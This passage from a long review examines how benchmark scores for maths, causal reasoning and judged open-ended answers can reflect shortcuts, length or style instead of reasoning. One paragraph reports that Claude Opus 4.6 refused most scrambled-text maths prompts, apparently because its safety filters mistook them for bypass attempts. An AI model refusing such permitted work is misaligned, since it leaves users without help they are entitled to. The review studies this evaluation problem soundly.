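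Of 34 models, 28 did worse on the 520 rewritten problems than on the originals. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost the most, falling from 75.4% to 63.8%, but most open models that did worse lost less than six points. Two Claude models lost 3.3 points each, GPT-5 lost 0.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2. One original problem is worth 0.77 points, so GPT-5's loss is equivalent to a single problem. Kirtane and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with so few originals, losses of two or three points are also hard to tell from chance.

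The rewriting did not always preserve the meaning. One original problem concerns two dog walkers, Denali with 16 dogs and Nate with 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali, so

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x),

which gives x = 5. In the version that Kirtane and colleagues use as their illustration, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio is that of her first editions to his signed copies. If Bob gives her y signed copies, however, she still has only 16 first editions. Read literally, the second half of the equation becomes 16/(12 − y), and the answer is 8. The reference answer is still 5, so a model could lose credit for reading the problem carefully.

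Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoid such slips by transforming the text mechanically. They argue that when a model fails on new numbers, it is impossible to tell whether its reasoning or its arithmetic was at fault. They therefore keep every number unchanged in their 13 transformations of problems from the AIME, an American school competition. Each transformation can be exactly reversed. Some redefine words, so that "most" means "least". Others reverse the letters of each word, mix two problems together character by character, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt nearly always explains how to recover the original.

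The average fall in accuracy was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron. All the models did relatively well with redefined words. The open models did much worse when the transformation split words into characters, and some scored 0% on those items. The direction of the text also affected accuracy. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran along the columns.

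These edits leave the mathematics unchanged but add a decoding task. The models had to recover the text and solve the problem within 32,000 tokens, and Golikov and colleagues counted answers that reached the limit as failures. A low score may therefore come from misreading the grid or running out of tokens. In a separate experiment with ordinary text, open models became less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve several in one response. Long decoding could interfere with solving the problem in the same way.

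The average can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, almost as much as Nemotron's, but mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. Refusals are a problem for users, but we can't learn from them how the model solves mathematics problems.

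### Documents about invented people and places

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, extended the template method to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, organisations, numbers and dates. Rules kept totals correct and events in order, and new numbers came from limited ranges around the old ones, which controlled their size better than GSM-Symbolic did. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole documents, for the same reason that the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic resampled whole questions.

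All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious documents when a question required reasoning and the replacements changed its answer. Their accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8. Accuracy fell most, by up to 15.7 points, on inference questions that were not mainly about numbers or dates. The falls were smaller when averaged over all types of question, and Sonnet went from 95.7% to 92.3%. Giving GPT-OSS-20B more room to reason did not close its gap, which was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest.

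Direct recall of facts about the real documents cannot account for most of the errors on the fictitious ones. If models were skipping the reasoning and recalling those facts, their wrong answers should often match them, but only between 1.0% and 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Recall could still raise scores on the real documents. For example, a model can use the end date of the Apollo programme from its training data to correct a misread date, but it has no such check for an invented programme.

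Accuracy also fell on questions that only required finding a fact in the text. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these questions, compared with 8.0 on reasoning questions with changed answers. The fall on fact-finding questions was significant for six of the nine models, though not for Sonnet. Unfamiliar names may simply make a text harder to process.

When the replacements left the correct answer to a reasoning question unchanged, accuracy fell significantly for only three models. This could mean that familiarity helps mainly when a model already knows the answer. Mistakes in the templates could produce a similar pattern, because the program had to fill in a new reference answer only for questions whose answers changed. The researchers checked the templates by hand and corrected almost half of the questions and answers that a language model had drafted, so a few errors may remain.

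### When a fall in accuracy is evidence of a shortcut

A fall in accuracy supports the claim that a model relies on shortcuts only if the edit did not change the question's difficulty, meaning or format. Each of these studies falls short on at least one of these. GSM-Symbolic used larger numbers than the original questions, some irrelevant clauses and reworded problems could be read in more than one way, and scrambling the text added a task unrelated to mathematics.

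To check for these problems, researchers can have people answer both versions of a sample of questions, as Gardner and colleagues did for contrast sets, which would reveal differences in difficulty and disputed answers. They can also have a program do the arithmetic. Harmless paraphrases provide a baseline for general sensitivity to wording, as in Yang and colleagues' medical tests. Refusals and empty answers should be reported separately so they aren't counted as reasoning failures. The analysis should treat all versions of a question as one cluster, because a thousand more versions of Sophie's problem would add little information about how a model handles other problems.

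Mirzadeh and colleagues were probably right that GSM8K scores somewhat overstated how well the small open models of 2023 and 2024 would do on similar new questions. Their explanation is less certain, because larger numbers account for part of the drop in accuracy in some models, and GSM8K questions in the training data could account for more. Phi-2, whose accuracy fell most clearly, was mostly failing at arithmetic. The case is weaker still for GPT-4o, which lost almost no accuracy when the names and numbers changed and whose large drop with irrelevant clauses has a plausible alternative explanation.

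Small open models released since then still lose accuracy under plain rewording, some by around ten points. Rewording alone had little measurable effect on the best of the leading models up to early 2026, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lost several points when familiar facts were replaced with invented ones. This is a reason to discount scores on well-known material slightly. The drop doesn't show that the model cannot reason, since it still correctly answered more than nine in ten questions about invented people and events.

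## Shortcuts in tests of causal reasoning

Some benchmarks contain direct questions about causes. A model can answer them through causal inference, but it can also use memorized facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, or regularities in the wording. Programs generate most of the questions by creating a causal graph, calculating the correct answer and filling in sentence templates. This avoids the crowd workers' habits that affected NLI, but the templates introduce their own regularities.

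### Corr2Cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Corr2Cause benchmark. Each item lists all the correlations and independences among two to six lettered variables and states that there are no other variables. The model then has to decide whether a given causal claim must be true.

In one item, A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and the claim is that A directly causes C. A and B would correlate if A caused C and C caused B, if the chain ran the other way, or if C caused both. The only remaining graph has A and B both causing C, so the claim is valid. If there are only two variables and they correlate, the claim that A causes B is invalid, because B might cause A.

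The letters are meant to prevent a model from relying on world knowledge. Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4 turn some items into stories, and one of these shows the risk. In it, ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance correlate, and there are no other variables. GPT-4 had the correct label in its prompt, but its explanation was that hot weather could cause both, which the item rules out.

About 85% of the 1,162 test claims are invalid, so a model that rejects every claim has an accuracy of about 85%. Jin and colleagues therefore used F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are valid) and recall (the share of valid claims that the model accepts). The best of 17 models in 2023 had an F1 of 33.4 out of 100, and GPT-4 had 29.1. Random guessing gives 20.4 and accepting every claim gives 26.4, so GPT-4 was hardly better than a model that accepts everything. GPT-4 rejected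 every claim of direct causation and accepted about 86% of the claims that two variables have a common cause.

Training models on about 206,000 Corr2Cause items greatly raised their scores. Jin and colleagues then changed the test items in two ways. They paraphrased the claims, for example replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects", and they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

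| Model trained on Corr2Cause | F1, original test | F1, paraphrased | F1, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 94.3 | 60.3 | 44.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

They had chosen these changes after searching for n-grams (here, sequences of up to four words) that predict the label. The ten strongest included "a cause", "a direct one" and "A causes something", and all ten predicted "invalid". These n-grams come from the templates for indirect causation, such as "E is a cause for B, but not a direct one". In the test set, about 8% of claims of indirect causation are valid, compared with 15% of all claims.

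These phrases cannot explain an F1 of 94.7, because correctly rejecting claims does not count toward that score. The trained models must also have used the premises, but in a way that depended on particular letters, since renaming the variables cannot change the correct answer. After the renaming, RoBERTa accepted only 30% of the valid claims under one template for indirect causation and 18% under the other. It may then have relied on the association between those phrases and "invalid".

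The paraphrasing test is less reliable because paraphrasing may have made some of the labels wrong. The paraphrase "E influences B through some mediator(s)" can be true when E also affects B directly, whereas the original template excludes a direct effect.

### CausalFlip

In *CausalFlip*, each test question resembles a training question that has the opposite answer. In one pair, the answer is "no" to whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon, and "yes" to whether the monsoon increases both. Other pairs reverse this pattern to stop models from learning that one type of question always has the same answer. In one of these, typing practice increases typing speed, but a city's budget week increases neither practice nor speed.

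The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, with 1,000 test questions for each of three causal structures.

| Training on CausalFlip | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning steps gradually dropped from the training objective | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

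The paper attributes the low scores after answer-only training to matching questions by meaning. But a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would score close to 0%, and this model did about as well as it had before training, so it seems to have learned little of any kind. A second small model, PowerMoE-3B, also stayed between 50% and 53%.

Reasoning steps may also improve scores by revealing the causal structure of events that reappear in the test. For the umbrella question, the steps state that there is no causal path from umbrella sales to traffic jams and that the monsoon has to be adjusted for, which nearly answers the test question about the same three events. Testing the model on events that appear in no training question would show whether it had learned a general method or only the causal structure of the events in its training data.

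Adding a passage irrelevant to the causal question before the reasoning steps lowered accuracy by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and 9.2 points for the one whose steps were gradually dropped.

### CLadder and its three kinds of story

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark from a team that overlaps with Corr2Cause's, contains about 10,000 yes/no questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the causal graph and the numbers needed to answer it, so a model has to apply causal rules but doesn't have to decide which facts are relevant.

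*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reproduces a question about whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles. Among patients not assigned the drug, 18% take it and 30% have freckles. Among those assigned it, 59% take it and 29% have freckles. If assignment affects freckles only through taking the drug, the answer is no, because assignment raised drug use by 41 percentage points and lowered the rate of freckles by one point.

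CLadder uses three kinds of story to separate inference from recall. Commonsensical stories agree with everyday knowledge, anti-commonsensical ones contradict it (for example, smoking prevents lung cancer), and nonsensical ones use invented words. A model that only recalls familiar causes should do well on the commonsensical stories, badly on the anti-commonsensical ones and no better than chance on the nonsensical ones.

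In 2023, GPT-4 scored 62% on CLadder, where chance is 50%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on the anti-commonsensical questions and 94.1% on the nonsensical ones when allowed to reason before answering. Knowledge of familiar causes cannot explain those scores.

### Caliper

Yu and Zhou tested the effect of familiar words by replacing them with placeholders, so that "smoking" becomes X₁ and "cancer" becomes X₂. This is an invariance test because the replacement is meant to leave the graph and the probabilities unchanged. They applied it to commonsensical CLadder questions and to two multiple-choice benchmarks, CRASS (counterfactuals) and e-CARE (everyday causes and effects). The table gives average accuracy before and after the replacement. The CLadder figures cover only questions about interventions.

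| Models | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters | 61.8% → 54.2% | 74.8% → 47.8% | 68.3% → 57.2% |
| Nine with 70 billion or more | 64.2% → 57.5% | 91.6% → 62.0% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

One small model gave the same answer to every CRASS and e-CARE item, so the averages for those benchmarks exclude it. The smaller models' CLadder accuracy fell most on familiar topics, by 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, but rose by 8.8 points on a story about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the original scores mostly reflect memorised associations between words.

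However, some of the edits did more than remove familiar words. In the edited freckles question, as printed, "freckles" is X₃ in the probabilities but X₂ in the final question, which therefore asks about something else. In another example, the probabilities still refer to people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X₂ coffee". The edits cause a more basic problem in CRASS and e-CARE, which test everyday knowledge. Once placeholders replace all the nouns, even a person might not be able to answer the questions.

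As a check, Yu and Zhou made the same replacements in CLadder's nonsensical stories, and accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the edits were harmless, because the models were already near chance on those stories and their accuracy had little room to fall.

The main experiments also scored answers without letting the models write out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average loss for the nine large models. It still lost about 15 points on each of the other two benchmarks, and around a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

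### What CLadder's generator left in

Clarke and colleagues examined the program that writes CLadder's questions. Running the program again produces new questions, so a model cannot have memorised them, but it can have learned regularities that occur in everything the program writes. Clarke and colleagues found several:

- For most questions about the average effect of an intervention, it is enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".
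- Questions about collider bias always have the answer "no" if they ask whether one variable affects another, and "yes" if they ask whether it does not. The program displays a correlation but never uses it to determine the answer.
- In one portion of the data, each story's effects run in consistent directions, so the topic alone often predicts the answer.

In the freckles question, comparing 30% with 29% gives the right answer without using the figures for who took the drug. The same rule fails on another question, which asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. That chance is 71% without the drug treatment and 76% with it, so the rule gives "yes". But the share of patients with a sister is 48% without the treatment and 8% with it, and the reference answer is "no".

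To measure how well such regularities predict the answers, the researchers generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. It received only surface features, such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contained certain phrases. It scored 87%, more than GPT-5.5 without reasoning (81.4%).

Clarke and colleagues also trained four open language models on published CLadder questions. Before training, the models scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. A 3-billion-parameter model improved at about the same rate as one with 32 billion. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns.

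Some of what the four models learned did carry over to CounterBench, a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. After 4,000 CLadder examples, their scores rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. But the random forest reached 79% on CounterBench, so this improvement does not require causal inference either. The two benchmarks probably share some surface regularities.

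Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a generator and its data private, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data.

### Whether strong models use these shortcuts

Copies of CLadder have been online since 2023, so the leading models may have learned the same regularities. Clarke and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for the models' high scores. When they removed the causal graph and background from the questions, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points of accuracy. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy was still 11 to 21 points above chance.

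These results show that the models could often answer without causal inference, but they don't show that the models skipped it when they had the information to use it. A model can guess a missing graph from a familiar story, much as models answered biomedical questions without the evidence passages. A few questions, including those on collider bias, could always be answered without the numbers.

The scores for individual question types don't fit the shortcut explanation well. A "deterministic counterfactual" is a question about what would have happened in a case where the causes fully determine the outcome.

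| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% |

Collider bias questions have the simplest shortcut, yet GPT-5.2 did little better than chance on them. The surface features did not help the random forest on deterministic counterfactuals, but both language models did well. The models may have found cues that the forest's features missed, but it is at least as plausible that they reasoned their way to the answers.

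CounterBench provides the best evidence that models lack a general ability to reason about counterfactuals. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% on it with reasoning, and every other commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48% and 53%. A general ability should have carried over to this benchmark. But it is odd that such different models all scored so close to chance. The prompt's request for a one-word answer could also have caused this, as could a difference between the models' interpretation of the questions and the one used in the answer key. Reading the models' reasoning on a sample of wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

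A model can also answer wrongly even when its internal activations contain relevant information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 anti-commonsensical CLadder questions. The models' yes/no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, found the right answer at least 96.9% of the time. Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on commonsensical questions, so it wasn't just detecting what is usually true. But it worked almost as well on the smallest model as on the largest, and surface features predict many CLadder answers. The probe may therefore have picked up those features instead of the result of a causal inference.

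Corr2Cause gives clearer evidence of success because its variables are letters, so models have no familiar story to recall. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave models the steps of a standard method for inferring causal graphs from correlations. Without training on the benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 66.3 with a single prompt and 83.8 when each of four steps had its own prompt. DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.6 and 79.8. *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) reports lower scores for another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, which reached 32.7 when it answered directly and 48.3 when it first built a graph.

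Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used only the original wording and variable names, and their prompts supplied the method. The result therefore shows that the models could carry out a causal inference, but not that they would have chosen the right procedure themselves. The prompts were staged, so the intermediate work could also be checked. Both o3-mini and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored an F1 of 1.00, rounded to two decimals, at identifying which variables were directly connected. They could not have done this from a phrase like "a cause", because that phrase occurs in the claim and the connections have to be worked out from the premise.

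## Length and style in scores given by judges

A request for travel advice, unlike an arithmetic problem or a multiple-choice question, has no reference answer. To score answers to such open-ended requests, researchers can ask people or a language model (called a judge) to pick the better of two answers, or they can have a reward model, trained on human preferences, score each answer. Length, formatting and tone can affect all of these scores independently of quality. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

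### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions chosen to resemble real users' requests. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can raise its win rate a great deal just by writing more. Against its own standard answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

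To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ],

where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The θ terms stand for the strength of each model. Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the preference. The tanh function makes each additional word count for less. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set Δ to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate.

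Suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions and 600 words longer on the rest. The judge prefers the model 40% of the time when the lengths match and 64% of the time when its answer is longer, so its raw win rate is 52%. The standard deviation of the length difference is 300 words, and tanh(600/300) is 0.96. Without the instruction term, the regression fits these figures with θₘ − θ_b = −0.41 and φ = 1.02. Setting Δ to zero gives a win rate of logistic(−0.41), or 40%, so the model now looks clearly worse than the baseline instead of slightly better.

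The table shows how far the correction reduced the effect of asking for concise or detailed answers.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

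The gap almost disappeared for Mixtral, but about 12 points remained for the older GPT-4 and for Claude 2.1. The regression may have missed part of the effect of length for these two models, or their detailed answers may have been better.

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Controlling for length raised the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

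Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard, because style affects human votes too. When LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to the regression behind the leaderboard, the ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added tone and emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena warns that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

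### When a longer answer is a better one

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator between the model and the judge's preference. The raw win rate then reflects the model's total effect, and the length-controlled win rate estimates its direct effect, which excludes any effect through length. Stolfo and colleagues applied the same distinction to arithmetic. The estimate is right only if the regression has the correct form and includes every variable that affects both length and preference.

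The content of an answer often affects both its length and the judge's preference. In the example above, the 600 extra words might come from requests for a packing list, where the model named more useful items than the baseline did. Those items make the answer longer and make the judge prefer it. The regression has no variable for them, so it attributes their effect to length and removes it. If the extra words were padding, the data would look the same and the corrected win rate would still be 40%.

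Dubois and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of this problem. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The cut answers nearly always lost, and the regression attributed the losses to their length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

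Experiments that vary length and content separately can show which of them a judge responds to. In Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, a GPT-4 judge preferred detailed answers to standard ones and standard answers to concise ones. But repeating an answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, so the judge was not rewarding length alone. Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This method needs no regression, but a model still gets no credit for choosing to write a fuller answer than the baseline.

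*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a language model had expanded one answer to nearly three times its length without adding facts. Each judge's score on these pairs is the share where it chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured the longer answers most, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) and GPT-4o (−0.04) chose the shorter answer slightly more often, but with so few pairs their scores are indistinguishable from zero. In the other 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. All five could recognise completeness, but at least the two with the highest scores also favoured padding.

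A correction can also be tested by whether it improves agreement with labels that do not come from the model being corrected. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimated the part of 33 reward models' scores that depended on length and subtracted it. The models' average performance rose by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The same correction could make scores less accurate on requests where better answers need to be longer.

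### RATE

A regression relies on differences between existing answers. An evaluator can instead ask a language model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, but the model may also correct spelling or tidy the formatting. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting every answer twice.

Let R(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. The attribute of interest, W, is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that gives W the value w. If the original answer is long, its estimated effect of length is

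R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)),

and if it is short, the estimate is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average over all answers estimates the effect of length on the reward. The calculation does not use the original answer's reward. The rewriting model produced both answers in each comparison, so both should have its spelling and formatting.

An answer about solid-state drives had a reward of 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version received 0.174, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the reward was 0.163. Comparing the longer version with the original suggests that length added 0.040, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it added only about 0.01, so most of the apparent effect came from other changes made in the rewriting.

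Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must change the reward by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. Second, they must follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriting model changes the attribute W. Under the first assumption, the reward R is the sum of two parts, one that depends on W and the unchanged content, and another, b, that depends on the unintended features. Comparing an original with its rewrite then leaves an error of b(original) − b(rewrite), while comparing two rewrites leaves b(second rewrite) − b(first rewrite), which averages to zero under the second assumption.

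To test this, they chose an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that do. One review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the errors, which raised the reward to −5.6. A second rewrite made it begin with "It" again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an estimated effect of −2.0 for the initial vowel, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives zero. As the researchers added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average rewards both moved further from zero, but RATE's estimate stayed close to it.

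They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores for about 9,000 film reviews. They varied the link between length and sentiment from none to complete, where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain comparison changed greatly as the link grew stronger, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. One of the models was designed to reduce an earlier model's length bias, and by RATE's estimates it reduced that bias by less than it first appeared to.

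The method is cheap (rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs roughly $60), but it can't fully separate length from content. GPT-4o lengthened the answer about solid-state drives partly by explaining its points, so even the remaining 0.010 may be a reward for the explanation. More generally, if the rewriting model adds lists when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the second assumption fails and the effect of the lists doesn't cancel. Some attributes also don't fit the text. When the researchers changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

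### Comparing models' preferences with people's

If style affects the reward, that is a fault only if people don't prefer the same style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges.

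The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

People also often disagreed with each other about length. The published agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the pairs that had a majority choice. Some of the disagreement between models and people may therefore be noise in the human votes.

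Models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but the reward models did so about as often as people. Without the human votes, structure would have looked like the worst bias of the five. In Soumik's study, two annotators preferred text with markdown (headings, lists and bold type) to plain prose only 57% of the time, while four of his five judges preferred it 73–97% of the time on the same pairs. He used only 30 pairs, so the two studies don't settle how much formatting people want.

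Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with further training. They took pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and kept the label. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in preference for answers with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
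|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were statistically significant. Since the added feature always appeared in the rejected answer, the models learned to penalise it rather than ignore it. That helps when a model overvalues a feature, but before this training the reward models favoured structure about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less.

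Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found similar overcorrection in newer reward models whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. They used grade-school maths problems, where correctness doesn't depend on length. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184) and a wordier version of the correct one (477). A model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is ordinary or wordy. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct solution was ordinary, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several of the newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was wordy, so they sometimes chose a wrong answer because it was shorter. Removing a direction associated with wordiness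 from the models' internal representations narrowed the accuracy gap between ordinary and wordy solutions in both the older and newer models, without lowering accuracy on the ordinary ones.

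## Experiments that plant shortcuts or rebalance training data

Some newer reward models undervalued long answers, probably because of how their training data was selected. Tests of finished models can't confirm this, because the models also differ in many other ways. Researchers who control the training data can train the same model twice and change only how often a cue agrees with the label. If the two versions behave differently, the correlation in the data caused the difference.

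Some researchers plant a new correlation in the training data, while others add edited examples to weaken an existing one. Both methods show how a correlation can affect a model, but they are weaker evidence about how much it matters in ordinary training, where the data contains many correlations.

### Sentence structure and subject area

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models associate a sentence's structure, defined as its sequence of parts of speech, with a subject area. "Where is Paris located?", for example, is an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. A model that has mostly seen this sequence in geography questions might answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

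To plant such an association, they took facts from Wikipedia that link two things, such as a place and its country. The facts covered four areas (places, people, organisations and creative works), and each area got its own sentence structure. The wording was neutral, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so only the structure indicated the area. They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples, then asked the models to complete facts in sentences with the area's own structure or another area's. The table gives the share of correct completions for each.

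| Test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

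Within an area, substituting antonyms barely lowered the scores, even though it changed the sentence's meaning. Substituting random words lowered them a great deal, so structure alone was not enough to produce the answer, although it was in the Paris example.

Some of the loss across areas may be unrelated to subject matter, because the models had seen each fact in only one structure and any new structure could make it harder to recall. Paraphrases within the same area give a rough estimate of this effect. For the smallest model, such a paraphrase lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.53, not far above the 0.42 for another area's structure. For the largest, a paraphrase lowered the score by only 0.10, while another area's structure lowered it by 0.54. The largest model's results are therefore much better evidence that a model had linked structures to subjects.

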